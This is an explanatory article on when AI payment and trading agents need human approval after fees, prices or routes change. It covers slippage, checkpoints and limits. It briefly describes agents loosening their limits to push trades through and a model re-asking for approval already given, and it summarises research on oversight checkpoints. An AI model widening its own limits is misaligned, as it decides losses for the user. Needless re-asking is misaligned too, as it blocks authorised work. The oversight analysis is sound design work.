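# Human approval of AI agents' payments and trades when fees, prices or routes change

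## What can change between an instruction and a payment?

A financial agent is software built on a language model that can plan and carry out payments, transfers or trades for a person or firm. Someone tells it what they want (pay this invoice by Friday, move my savings into euros), and the agent looks for a way to do it, compares offers and sends the order. The price, fees or route may change before the money arrives, so the original approval may no longer match the payment the agent is about to make. This can happen with cards, bank transfers and cryptocurrency.

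Definitions of these agents vary. In *SoK*, a survey of their security, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "autonomous financial agent" for programs that don't need human approval for each transaction, and call software that waits for confirmation a co-pilot. A definition that covers both works better for questions about approval, since the same agent may pay small bills without approval but wait for it on large ones.

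A standing order pays automatically, but on terms that a person fixed at the start. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) describe a move from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay". Their example is a buyer who asks an agent for the latest book on some topic, from any platform, at the best price. That instruction names no seller, date or amount, so these terms are all set later. They also note that a language model can give different outputs to identical prompts. Two runs of one instruction can therefore end with different sellers or routes even if the market has not changed.

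### One payment from start to finish

Suppose a small firm in Chicago owes a supplier in Lyon €5,000. On Monday morning the owner tells an agent to pay by Friday, as cheaply as it can. The agent collects quotes. A quote is the price, fees and route that a provider offers for a transaction, usually for a short time. The route is the chain of banks, networks, exchanges or pools the money passes through. The best quote is $1.111 per euro plus a $12 fee, or $5,567 in total. The money would arrive on Wednesday, and the quote is valid for thirty minutes.

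The owner approves it two hours later, after lunch. By then the quote has expired, so the owner has approved terms that no provider still offers. The same provider now charges $1.115 per euro, bringing the total to $5,587. A second provider is now slightly cheaper, but it uses a different chain of banks and would take until Thursday.

Terms can still change between submission, when the agent hands the order to a bank, card network or blockchain, and settlement, when the payee has the money. An intermediary bank may deduct its own fee, so that €4,985 arrives for a €5,000 invoice. On a blockchain, other people's trades may go through first and change the price.

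The longest delay before submission is the wait for the owner's answer. Asking again starts another wait, and if the owner is slow to answer, the fee, price or route can change again.

Davidovic and Tourpe sort the same steps into three layers. In the first, the agent interprets the aim and makes a plan. In the second, fixed rules determine whether its proposal may go ahead. The third settles the instruction without altering or reinterpreting it. This is a recommended design, and existing systems may not follow it. Under this design, any check on changed terms belongs before settlement, because a settlement system has no step for finding out whether the payer still wants the deal.

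### The kinds of change

| What changes | What it is | Where it tends to show |
|---|---|---|
| Network fee | The charge for carrying the transaction; on a blockchain, "gas", which rises when the network is busy | At submission |
| Provider fee | The charge of the bank, wallet, exchange or shopping platform | In the quote, or only at checkout |
| Exchange-rate margin | The gap between the rate on offer and the market rate | Inside the quoted rate, often with no line of its own |
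| Shipping and tax | Additions that depend on the delivery address | At checkout |
| Slippage | The difference between the quoted result and the result obtained | Between quote and settlement |
| Price impact | How far an order moves the price against itself because it is large for the market | Inside the quote |
| Route | The chain through which the money passes | In any new quote, sometimes only after submission |
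| Settlement time | How long the payee waits for the money | After submission |
| Counterparty | The seller, exchange or other party on the far side of the deal | When the agent switches seller or route |

Some of these changes simply add to the bill. For instance, Davidovic and Tourpe record a 4 percent fee in early 2026 on purchases that agents completed through OpenAI's Instant Checkout, a way of buying inside ChatGPT.

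The exchange-rate margin is harder to see than the fee. If the market rate in the Chicago case was $1.10, the first quote contained a margin of $55, more than four times the visible fee. A provider could drop the $12 fee, widen the margin a little and appear cheaper while costing more. To catch this, the agent needs a reference price, which is a market price from a source independent of the quote.

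A change of route, timing or counterparty can leave the total unchanged, so a check that compares only totals will miss it. For example, an agent might deliver the same sum sooner by converting it into a stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. The price would stay the same, but the payer would be accepting a different risk. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that stablecoins have at times failed to hold that value under stress, and that converting money into crypto assets to speed up settlement can bring price swings and custody risks that ordinary payment systems do not have.

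### Price impact and slippage

People often use these two words interchangeably, but the difference matters for what an approval protects. It is easiest to see in a liquidity pool, a program on a blockchain that holds reserves of two assets and automatically trades with anyone at a price set by a formula. Many cryptocurrency trades take place in such pools. Early versions of Uniswap, a widely used exchange of this type, used the formula x·y = k, which means that, leaving fees aside, the product of the two reserves must be the same after a trade as before.

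Suppose a trader puts in an amount Δx of the first asset and takes out Δy of the second. Then (x + Δx)(y − Δy) = x·y, and solving for the output gives

Δy = y·Δx/(x + Δx).

In a pool that holds $1,000,000 worth of each asset, an order of $10,000 returns 1,000,000 × 10,000/1,010,000, or about $9,901, so the price impact is about 1%. An order of $100,000 returns about $90,909, an impact of about 9%, and an order of $1,000,000 returns half its value. The shortfall as a share of the order is Δx/(x + Δx), where Δx is the order and x is the pool's holding of the asset being sold, so it depends only on the size of the order relative to the pool. Newer pools let their funders concentrate money around particular prices, which changes these figures, but an order that is large for the pool still gets a worse price.

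Slippage comes from something that happens after the quote, so none of that is slippage. The pool quoted $90,909 for the $100,000 order from the start. Suppose instead that the trader with the $10,000 order has a quote of $9,901, and someone else's $20,000 order in the same direction reaches the pool first. The $10,000 order now brings only about $9,518, 3.9% below its quote.

Traders guard against this by setting a slippage tolerance, the largest shortfall from the quote that they will accept. If the shortfall is larger, the trade is cancelled. A tolerance of 1% would have stopped the $10,000 trade. It doesn't protect against price impact, because the quote already includes it. On the $100,000 order, a 1% tolerance sets a floor of $90,000, and the trade can pass every check and go through exactly as quoted, at a loss of $9,091. Price impact on a far larger scale caused a disastrous $50 million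 swap at Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service, in March 2026.

Products define "slippage" differently. Uniswap's glossary uses it for the total difference between expected and actual price, which may include price impact. Cosmos' *Understanding Quote Quality Metrics*, documentation for a routing service, uses it for the largest allowed difference, or tolerance. *The Constant Product Formula*, a university lecture by Osterrieder (2026), treats slippage and price impact as separate concepts, a distinction worth keeping. A user who tells an agent to "keep slippage under 1%" may think this limits the whole loss, but depending on the software, it may limit only the part that arises after the quote.

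### Aggregators and solvers

Splitting a large order into pieces does not change the total output if all the pieces go to the same pool, according to a proof in Osterrieder's lecture. In the example above, the first $50,000 would bring about $47,619 and the second about $43,290, again making $90,909. Splitting the order between two pools, each the same size as the first, would bring about $47,619 from each, or $95,238 in total, and reduce the impact from 9% to under 5%.

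An aggregator is a service that finds such splits by comparing prices across many exchanges or pools, then divides the order among them. A solver is a firm or program that competes with others to fill an order. The user signs a statement of what they will sell and the least they will take for it, and the winning solver chooses the route or supplies the asset from its own stock. Uniswap offers both kinds of trade, and a field in each quote shows whether the order will go through pools or to solvers.

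An aggregator's quote can show a definite route, so software can detect and display a later change to it. With solvers, the route remains open until one of them wins the order, so the user is approving a result rather than a route, and the minimum output is the term to protect. That minimum depends on the quote, so if the quote already includes a 9% price impact, a minimum set just below it will too.

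The route of a bank payment can also change. Davidovic and Tourpe describe agents that choose among correspondent banks (banks that pass on payments for other banks), local partners and token-based networks according to current cost and performance. These agents also choose when to convert the currency.

### Undoing a payment

The cost of a wrong approval depends partly on whether anyone can reverse the payment, and the three main types of payment differ a good deal in how reversible they are.

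Card payments are the easiest to reverse. The issuer authorises the purchase at once, but the money usually reaches the merchant a day or more later, and the merchant can cancel in between. Afterwards the cardholder can dispute the charge, and the issuer can take the money back from the merchant's bank, which is called a chargeback. Chargebacks suit cases of fraud, missing goods or wrong amounts better than cases where a buyer's agent paid the correct amount for a poor deal. Mastercard expects purchases by agents to increase demand for this sort of protection, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Cards Will Power the Prompt Economy* (2026).

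An instant bank transfer reaches the payee within seconds (ten at most for instant euro payments in the European Union). There is no cancellation period. Getting the money back generally depends on the payee's consent, or on a refund scheme if the cause was fraud.

Once the network has confirmed a blockchain transfer, the payer usually has nobody to appeal to and must rely on the recipient to send the money back, although the issuers of some stablecoins can freeze tokens. The transfer's legal status can be less certain than its technical status. Davidovic and Tourpe list settlement on ledgers without statutory recognition as a separate risk.

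In the US, Regulation E protects electronic transfers from consumer bank accounts, but the protection depends on whether the consumer authorised the transfer, according to *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, an article by Klungness, Arruda Rosenthal and colleagues from the law firm Fenwick. It is unresolved whether giving an agent access to an account counts as authorising what the agent then does, and Regulation E leaves open what happens if the agent breaks its instructions. These protections do not currently cover cryptocurrency-native payment systems. So a person may find it hard to reverse a payment they would never have approved, even where reversal is technically possible.

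### Limits, checkpoints and kill switches

One way to keep control of an AI agent that makes payments or trades is to set limits in advance, such as a maximum amount, a list of permitted payees or a slippage tolerance. Some digital wallets enforce these limits themselves, so an order outside them fails even if the agent tries to place it. Some payment protocols also include the limits in a mandate, a signed record of what the user has authorised.

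An approval checkpoint is a point at which the agent may not continue until a person agrees. Davidovic and Tourpe favour human approval for high-value or high-risk transactions, though they note that the delay can also cause harm, for instance by making a hedge against price movements less effective. A kill switch immediately ends an agent's power to start transactions and, where possible, cancels pending ones, but it cannot recall a transfer that has already settled.

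Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy, from agents that only advise to agents that run a portfolio under broad goals. At the second level, the agent carries out, within strict limits, types of transaction that its user has already approved, and humans approve any exceptions. A changed fee or route raises the hardest questions at this level, because someone must have decided what counts as an exception.

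### How much agents pay today

AI agents still make few payments in ordinary commerce. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said on an October 2026 earnings call that such payments would remain "very small" relative to the company's business over the following year. The article also gives an estimate that Mastercard cited in July: agents mediate 0.4% of the world's online purchases by number and 0.2% by value, which would make the average agent purchase about half the usual size. In early September McInerney had said that consumers use AI to shop but do not yet hand agents control of payment (PYMNTS, *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*, 2026). Visa is building infrastructure ahead of demand, with nearly 50 live AI partners and an expectation that the number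 will double within months.

China may be less different than it first looks, because people may well have confirmed many of the AI payments reported there. Alipay, the payment company, announced more than 120 million AI payments in a single week of February 2026. That week supplied about two fifths of its running total, which was 300 million in late May, according to FashionUnited's *Alipay introduces artificial intelligence payment infrastructure*. The total includes purchases through shopping apps and smart glasses.

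Payments between machines are far more common and much smaller. The main system is x402, a protocol that makes payment part of a web request. A program requests a resource, the server replies with a price, and the program repeats its request with a signed payment attached. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million such payments on one blockchain, Base, by the third quarter of 2026. Over 87% were for less than ten cents.

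Most x402 payments may come from ordinary scripts, which leave the same trace as agents. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the firm TRM Labs, found $52.7 million in x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025. Hodge then removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of agents. The tests rely on varied prices, so they may miss an agent that keeps buying one service at one price. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* estimates the whole protocol's adjusted volume at about $15 million, below Hodge's $25.62 million.

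Approval checkpoints hardly exist in this part of the market. A developer puts an allowance into the agent's wallet, and the agent spends it without asking anyone about each purchase. The payments are under ten cents each, so having a person review one would cost more than the purchase, and the allowance has to serve as the approval. Hodge notes that monitoring also works poorly, because these payments fall below almost every threshold for value but exceed almost every threshold for the number of payments.

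## When is a change worth stopping to ask about?

When an agent asks about changed terms, the user has to stop and read the question, and the price may move while the agent waits. This happens even when the answer changes nothing, so the agent should ask only when the answer is likely to be worth the interruption and the risk of a price change.

One way to work this out is to compare asking with simply going ahead. Let q be the chance that the user would reject the new terms, and L the loss the user would avoid by rejecting them. A question prevents this loss only if the user notices the change, which happens with probability d. There is also a chance of 1 − q that the user would have been happy with the new terms. In that case the question can only do harm, because with probability f the user refuses a good deal by mistake and loses its value, B. Every question also costs c in attention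 and w in delay. Asking is therefore worth

q·d·L − (1 − q)·f·B − c − w

and the agent should ask if the result is above zero.

### A fee that rises from $4 to $31

Suppose a user approved a transfer with a network fee of $4, and the fee has since risen to $31. If the agent waits for a quieter hour, the fee will probably fall back to $4, so L is $27. Suppose there is a 40% chance the user would reject the higher fee and an 80% chance they would notice it. Suppose also that users never refuse a good deal by mistake (f = 0), and that attention and delay together cost $1.50. Asking is worth 0.4 × 0.8 × $27 = $8.64 before costs and $7.14 after them, so the agent asks.

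If the fee had risen by only $1, fewer users would mind. With q at 20%, asking would be worth 0.2 × 0.8 × $1 = $0.16, about a tenth of what the question costs, so the agent would go ahead without asking.

The agent needs only a rough estimate of q. With f = 0, asking is worthwhile whenever q is above (c + w)/(d·L), which is about 7% for the $27 rise. Asking about the $1 rise is never worthwhile, because the question costs more than the dollar it could save.

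The size of L depends on the alternative to paying today. If the fee will still be $20 tomorrow, rejecting today's fee saves only $11, and the question is worth $3.52 before costs. The agent should also measure L from the terms the user last approved, not from the previous quote. Otherwise the fee could rise from $4 to $31 in 27 steps of $1 without the agent ever asking.

A low d can also mislead. If users noticed the higher fee only 10% of the time, the question would be worth $1.08 before costs, and the formula would favour going ahead. The value is low because the question is a poor safeguard, which doesn't justify paying $31. The agent should ask a clearer question or hold the payment.

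Setting f to zero overstates the value of asking. Suppose one user in ten refuses a good deal by mistake, and the transfer is worth $50 to a user who wants it. Mistaken refusals then cost 0.6 × 0.1 × $50 = $3 on average, and asking is still worth $4.14. If the transfer instead prevents a $500 late-payment penalty, mistaken refusals cost $30 on average, and the agent does better to pay the higher fee without asking.

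### Acting, asking or doing nothing

This reasoning is much older than language models. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) judges a clarifying question by its value of information, meaning how much the answer would improve the decision, and traces that idea to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966). Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) used the same kind of calculation to decide when software should interrupt people.

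His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that examined each email its user opened and estimated the probability, p, that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. The expected value of opening the calendar is

p·u(act, wanted) + (1 − p)·u(act, unwanted)

where each u is the value of that outcome to the user, on a scale from zero to one. Doing nothing and asking have formulas of the same form. Asking is usually better than an unwanted action and worse than a wanted one, so it tends to come out ahead when p is in the middle. This gives two thresholds: LookOut did nothing below the lower one, acted above the upper one and asked in between. Users could also set the two thresholds themselves.

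An unwanted payment may be irreversible, so u(act, unwanted) is much lower than it is for an unwanted calendar window, which the user can close in a second. This raises the upper threshold close to certainty.

Horvitz's third option, doing nothing, matters for payments too. It means refusing the new terms and leaving the money where it is. Asking beats refusing when

(1 − q)·(1 − f)·B > q·(1 − d)·L + c + w.

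The left side is the value of the good deals the user approves. The right side is the cost of the bad deals the user approves by mistake, plus the cost of asking.

Asking the user for approval is a weak defence when the possible loss is large and waiting costs little. Suppose a $5,000 invoice in a known supplier's name lists a new bank account, and there is a 5% chance that a fraudster sent it. Paying today is worth $20 more than waiting for the supplier to confirm the account by phone. If the user spots a fraud 80% of the time, asking gains an average of 0.95 × $20 = $19 from paying genuine invoices today, but loses an average of 0.05 × 0.2 × $5,000 = $50 to frauds the user misses. The agent should therefore refuse to pay until someone has called the supplier.

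If the user ignored its question, LookOut made an apologetic gesture and disappeared without creating an appointment. A payment agent also needs to default to not acting when the user doesn't answer, since they haven't agreed to anything.

### What a question costs

How much a question burdens the user depends on what else they are doing. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one person. They assign separate penalties for notifying the person and for having them answer, and add a penalty for every period a task waits. An agent can also withdraw a question, in which case only the notification penalty applies. A payment agent could do this if the fee fell back to $4 before the user looked at the prompt.

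Their model also favours asking early in some cases. The delay matters less if the agent has other work to do while it waits. For example, it could ask about a new payee while it is still collecting quotes. The order of the answers also matters, because the other questions wait while the person answers one. In 864 simulated sets of tasks, a method that took this into account cost 18 to 31% less on average than three common rules for when to ask. However, Wang and colleagues assume that the person's answers are always correct, which amounts to setting d to 1 and f to 0.

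Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested whether a calculation of this kind works better than a fixed confidence threshold. A language model estimated what the user might want, simulated the possible answers to a question and asked only if the expected gain was larger than a set penalty for asking. The tasks included choosing flights and shopping online. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It also took the stakes into account. With the same penalty per question, it kept asking for longer about a medical diagnosis than about a guessing game. It did less well when the penalty was very high. At the highest penalty tested, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0.

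Sometimes an agent can act first and let the user correct it afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes this option in its comparison. Acting first suits a shopping basket, or a card purchase that the merchant can still cancel, but a correction comes too late once an instant transfer or a blockchain payment has settled.

The reviewer's reliability limits how much asking can help. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a junior agent can hand its task to a senior one. At the last step, it should do so only if its own chance of being right is below r − γ/L, where r is the senior agent's reliability, γ the cost of the handover and L the cost of an error. If the senior agent is right 80% of the time, a junior agent that is 85% likely to be right should never hand over, however high the stakes. A user's power to veto a payment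 differs from a handover because the agent's own checks still apply, but reliability plays much the same part as d does in the earlier formula.

### Can the agent estimate the chance of a rejection?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive that an agent should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least 1 minus the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of an error. With the fee example's figures of $1.50 and $27, the threshold is about 94%. The formula for asking gives the same result when d = 1 and f = 0.

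They then tested eight language models on records of real human decisions, including loan approvals. They told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be, and looked for the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. This was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same family. For two other models it was above 100%, so they would usually escalate even when certain to be right. Most models also misjudged their own accuracy, and 66% of the estimates were too high. All eight models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the exact figures may no longer hold. But the larger model in a family was not reliably better than the smaller one, so newer models may still have these problems.

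Telling a model how bad mistakes were helped only some of the time. When the researchers told Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, its share of correct decisions rose only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Adding extended reasoning raised it to 78.8%. After training on worked calculations, the model made almost no mistakes, but when the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, it made up a figure and its score fell to about 84%.

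The calculation is easy once the inputs are known, but finding them is hard. For a payment, ordinary code can read the change in price from the two quotes and do the calculation. The best source for q is probably a record of how often this user, or similar users, turned down changes of the same kind, and a language model's own confidence estimate is a poor substitute for it.

### Checkpoints in a longer task

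An agent may take a dozen steps to make a purchase, and any of them can go wrong. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied how often a person should check on such a task.

The researchers first watched eight people use three existing agents for jobs such as booking travel and filling a grocery basket. The participants mostly dealt with errors in the same way. They checked the final result and, if it looked wrong, went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake. They then corrected that step, and the agent redid everything from that point. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check.

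Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula for placing checkpoints. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i and will next check at step j. The expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = C(j) + P(i, j)·T\*(j) + Σ E(m)·[D(m) + K(m) + R(m, j) + T\*(m − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. The terms are:

- C(j), the time the user needs to confirm the work at step j
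- P(i, j), the chance that every step since i is correct
- E(m), the chance that the first error is at step m
- D(m), the time needed to inspect the steps from i + 1 to m
- K(m), the time needed to explain the correction
- R(m, j), the time the agent needs to redo steps m to j
- T\*(n), the shortest expected time to finish from step n, if the user checks at the best points from there on

A program solves this by starting at the last step, where there is always a check, and working backwards to find the best next checkpoint for each earlier step. The best checkpoints are closer together when steps are less reliable. In a simulated 16-step task, the best plan had a check at nearly every step when each step was 70% reliable, and only one at the end when each was 99% reliable.

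In the main experiment, 48 participants supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant did each kind of task twice, once with the planned checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. Each confirmation was 38% quicker because participants had only the latest steps to judge.

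Checkpoints saved the most time, about 29%, when the error came early. They saved about 2% when it came in the middle and made the task 4.5% longer when it came late.

### What changes when the mistake is a payment

The formula minimises time and assumes that the agent can repair a mistake by redoing the step. That assumption holds for a shopping basket but not for a settled payment. Zhou and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest changing the formula to count money and risk as well as time when a step has to be redone. They also suggest looking into compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is thought to be.

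In this model, the user checks a step after the agent has carried it out, so if the step sends an irreversible payment, the user can only discover the loss. Adding money to the cost of redoing a step would not solve this. A designer would have to split the payment into a step that prepares it and a step that sends it, with a compulsory check between them. The formula could still place the earlier checkpoints.

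The time saving is also smallest near the end of a task, when payments usually happen. The 13.54% figure therefore does little to support a check just before payment, and the main reason for one is the money at stake.

The 81% preference may not carry over either. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so the checkpoints were nearly always useful. Someone whose agent makes a mistake once in a hundred payments would mostly see prompts with nothing wrong, and might like them much less.

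Changed terms also don't always fit into the categories of correct and incorrect, which the model requires. In two of the hotel bookings in the first study, participants missed the error, partly because it was unclear what counted as one. For example, the agent sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. Similarly, some users would want a slower route with a lower fee and others wouldn't, so the agent has to know the user's preferences, which it can't learn by checking its own work more carefully.

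The finding about early errors does carry over. If an agent has the wrong payee or currency, every quote it collects is useless, so it makes sense to settle both before it compares prices.

### Simpler rules

Many designers will prefer a short list of tests to a formula. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) says an agent should escalate if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the cost is over budget.

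Each test can fail in the fee example. A blockchain transfer is irreversible, so under the irreversibility test the agent asks about the $1 rise as well as the $27 one, and even about transfers where nothing has changed. Irreversibility is more useful as a reason to raise L than as a reason to ask by itself. If the budget for fees is $50, the cost test flags neither rise. The confidence test may also miss both, since an agent can be certain that the fee is $31 without knowing whether the user would pay it.

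Still, software can enforce simple tests without estimating anyone's preferences, and users can understand them. The formula may be most useful beforehand, for deciding which tests to include and what thresholds to use.

In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) proposes tests that depend more closely on what has changed. An agent could make a small payment for an approved data service without asking. It would refer a new counterparty, an unusual amount, a change in the wallet's permissions or a trade with a large effect to a person, and a severe anomaly would pause the agent or end its authority. Gong also suggests reviewing cases where an agent is suspiciously confident in an unclear situation, because an attacker may have manipulated it into appearing certain.

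### Checks before each action

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, tested checks that run outside the language model, just before an action takes effect. They argue that the usual scoring methods reward agents for carrying on. An agent that correctly guesses a missing detail scores as well as one that checked, and some web tests give a score of zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a credit card number.

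The system has three checkpoints. The first blocks an action if a required detail is missing, as when a user asks for a $500 bonus for Sarah and the firm employs two Sarahs. The second checks the current state of the system, for example whether a server has really restarted, and tries up to five times. The third uses a separate language model to judge whether the user has explicitly authorised the action. This model is not given the agent's reasoning, so text that misleads the agent is less likely to mislead the model.

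The researchers ran seven models through 144 simulated scenarios. The agent was supposed to stop in 120 of them, and in the other 24 the user had already given clear approval. Each range in the table runs from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

| Set-up | Unsafe actions blocked | Authorised actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| No safety policy | 50.8–80.0% | 25.0–91.7% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 63.3–83.3% | 4.2–83.3% |
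| Checkpoints outside the model | 87.5–90.8% | 75.0–91.7% |

Instructions alone had erratic effects. With no policy, GPT-4o completed 79.2% of the authorised actions. With safety instructions, it completed only 4.2% because it kept asking for approval that the user had already given. With the checkpoints, it completed 91.7%, though part of that recovery may have come from the prompt used with them, which also told the agent not to ask again once the user had agreed.

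These results support putting the checks in ordinary software, but they provide less evidence about changed prices. The scenarios came from personnel work and server management, and Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian list financial transactions among the areas still to be tested. The third checkpoint also checks for approval at any point in the conversation. If a user approved a transfer with a $4 fee, the checkpoint might accept that as approval for the same transfer with a $31 fee. To catch the change, it would have to compare the new terms with the ones the user approved.

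### Which changes call for a question?

The table applies this reasoning to six common changes. New payees and unusual amounts are on Gong's list of reasons to involve a person, and the other rows follow from the two formulas. "Small" means that the most the user could lose is less than the cost of asking.

| Change | Proceed | Ask | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| New payee | If the payment is small and the user allows new payees | In most other cases | If new account details for a known payee are still unconfirmed |
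| Total above the user's limit | Never | If the limit marks the point where the user wants to be consulted | If the limit is an absolute maximum |
| Expired quote | If a new quote is no worse, or too little worse to justify a question | If the price, fee, route or timing is worse by more than that | If no provider will give a new quote |
| Changed asset, such as a stablecoin in place of dollars | If the user has already allowed the substitute | If the payee accepts it but the user has never allowed it | If the payee has not agreed to accept it |
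| Lost refund right | If the whole payment is small | If the payment is larger, since the user could now lose all of it | If the user asked for a refundable purchase |
| Route through an unknown party | Never | If the agent can identify the party and has no familiar route | If the agent cannot find out who the party is |

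## Which changes can limits set in advance settle?

Limits set in advance let an agent handle some changes without asking. Suppose the owner of the Chicago firm had told the agent on Monday that it could spend up to $5,600, as long as the supplier received the full €5,000 by Thursday. The agent could then have replaced the expired $5,567 quote with the new one at $5,587 and paid. It could also have chosen the slower, slightly cheaper provider. It would have needed to ask the owner only if every offer was too expensive or too slow.

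Limits set in advance can settle changes to any term that software can compare with a number or a list, such as a price, a fee, a date, a payee or a currency. The hard parts are choosing the number, deciding what to measure it from, and making sure the agent can't get around it.

### Slippage tolerance

Cryptocurrency traders already rely on a limit of this kind, slippage tolerance. The trading software converts the percentage into a minimum:

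minimum = quote × (1 − tolerance)

For a quote of 5,000 units and a tolerance of 0.5%, the minimum is 5,000 × 0.995 = 4,975 units. If the trade would bring in less, the exchange's program cancels it. The trader keeps the original asset but usually still pays a network fee for the attempt. MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, tells its users that this fee is unavoidable because it goes to the validators who run the network. An order can also have a time limit so that it can't go through long after the price has moved. In Uniswap's interface the limit is 30 minutes, according to Uniswap's *Why did my transaction fail?*

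If the tolerance is too tight, trades fail. A failed trade incurs the network fee, takes time to rebuild, and exposes the trader to price movements in the meantime, according to Uniswap's *Why Your Swaps Fail (And What You Can Do About It)* (2025). If each attempt fails with probability s, independently of the others, the trader pays for an average of s/(1 − s) failed attempts before one succeeds. At $4 in fees per failure, that is $4 if half of all attempts fail and $16 if 80% do. If widening the tolerance from 0.5% to 1% reduced failures from 80% to 50%, the trader would save an average of $12 in fees, but the minimum would fall from 4,975 to 4,950 units. If a unit is worth a dollar, the trader would risk another $25 to save $12, though they would not lose the full $25 every time.

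A tight tolerance also undermines the purpose of a limit, because every failed trade leads to another prompt if the agent needs approval for each new order.

If the tolerance is too loose, the trade goes through at a poor price. Uniswap (2025) gives the example of a quote for 10,000 USDC, a dollar stablecoin, with a 6% tolerance. The trader could receive 600 USDC less than the quote.

Other people can cause this loss deliberately. On many blockchains, anyone can see pending trades, and bots look for those whose limits allow a worse price than the current one. In a sandwich attack, the bot buys the same asset just before the user does, which pushes up the price, and sells it just after.

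In the pool from the earlier example, which holds $1,000,000 worth of each asset, a $10,000 order has a quote of $9,901. With a 5% tolerance, a bot can first trade about $26,100 in the same direction, which leaves the user with the minimum of $9,406. The bot then reverses its trade and makes about $505 before fees, roughly what the user lost. With a 0.5% tolerance, it can make only about $50. The bot must also pay the pool's fee on both trades, plus network fees, so at 0.5% the attack may not be profitable.

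The right setting depends on the market. Another guide by Uniswap (2025) suggests that a trader might need 1% or more for a new token with only $50,000 in its pool, because even small orders move the price. MetaMask makes users enter a custom value to go above 3%.

Some systems make a tight tolerance cheaper. In UniswapX, Uniswap's service for trades filled by solvers, the user pays no network fee if the trade doesn't go through, so the main drawback of a tight tolerance is delay. Uniswap reports, in an article promoting the service, that 99.5% of these trades are filled.

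A tolerance doesn't cover price impact, so Aave blocks trades with high price impact under a separate rule.

### Small rises that add up

Suppose a transfer has a $10 fee, and the agent may accept a rise of up to 5% without asking. While the agent waits to send it, the fee rises by 4% ten times. If the agent measures each rise from the previous fee, as in the earlier case of a fee that rose a dollar at a time, every rise is within the limit. But percentage rises also compound:

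$10 × 1.04¹⁰ = $14.80

The user pays 48% more, and the agent never asks a question. If the agent instead measures the limit from the $10 the user first approved, it can accept at most $10.50, so the second rise, to $10.82, is over the limit.

Slippage tolerance has the same weakness, because each new quote normally comes with a new minimum. Suppose an agent has a quote of 5,000 units with a 0.5% tolerance, so the minimum is 4,975, and the trade fails. It requests another quote, which is 0.5% lower, and that trade fails too. After ten such reductions, the quote is about 4,756 units and the minimum is about 4,732. Each order stayed within the tolerance, but the user may receive 5.4% less than the original quote. To prevent this, the agent should keep the original minimum of 4,975 when it gets a new quote, and go back to the user if no provider can meet it.

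The agent also shouldn't loosen the limit to get a trade through. Help pages for failed trades often suggest a higher tolerance, and an agent that reads one may treat that as the obvious fix. But raising the tolerance means agreeing to accept a worse price, and the agent would be making that decision for the user.

The starting point moves only when the user agrees to new terms. If the user accepts the $10.82 fee, a 5% limit then allows up to $11.36. The software needs to store the approved terms separately from the latest quote, preferably where the agent can't change them.

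### An American rule for payments that vary

American law has long dealt with a similar problem in recurring payments, such as a gas bill that a company collects from a customer's bank account. Regulation E requires the company or the bank to send written notice at least 10 days before a payment if the amount will differ from the previous payment or from the amount the consumer authorised (12 CFR 1005.10(d), in eCFR's *Preauthorized transfers*).

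Consumers have a right to notice of every change, but the company or bank may offer them the option of notice only when a payment falls outside a specified range, or only when it differs from the most recent payment by more than an agreed amount.

The second option lets small rises add up. Suppose a monthly bill starts at $100 and the consumer asks to hear only about changes of more than $10 from one month to the next. If the bill rises by $9 a month, it reaches $208 after a year and the consumer receives no notice. With a range of $80 to $120, the consumer would receive a notice at the third rise, when the bill reaches $127. A range is the better model for an agent because it stays fixed as the bill rises.

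The rest of the rule is harder to apply to agents. It covers payments that recur at regular intervals, so it doesn't apply to one-off purchases. Ten days' notice is also impossible for a quote that lasts thirty minutes. And the rule requires only notice, not consent, so the money leaves the account unless the consumer tells the bank to stop the payment at least three business days before it is due. That default may suit a gas bill, where a missed payment can have consequences, but an agent shouldn't pay a new price when the user hasn't answered a question about it.

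### Choosing the limit

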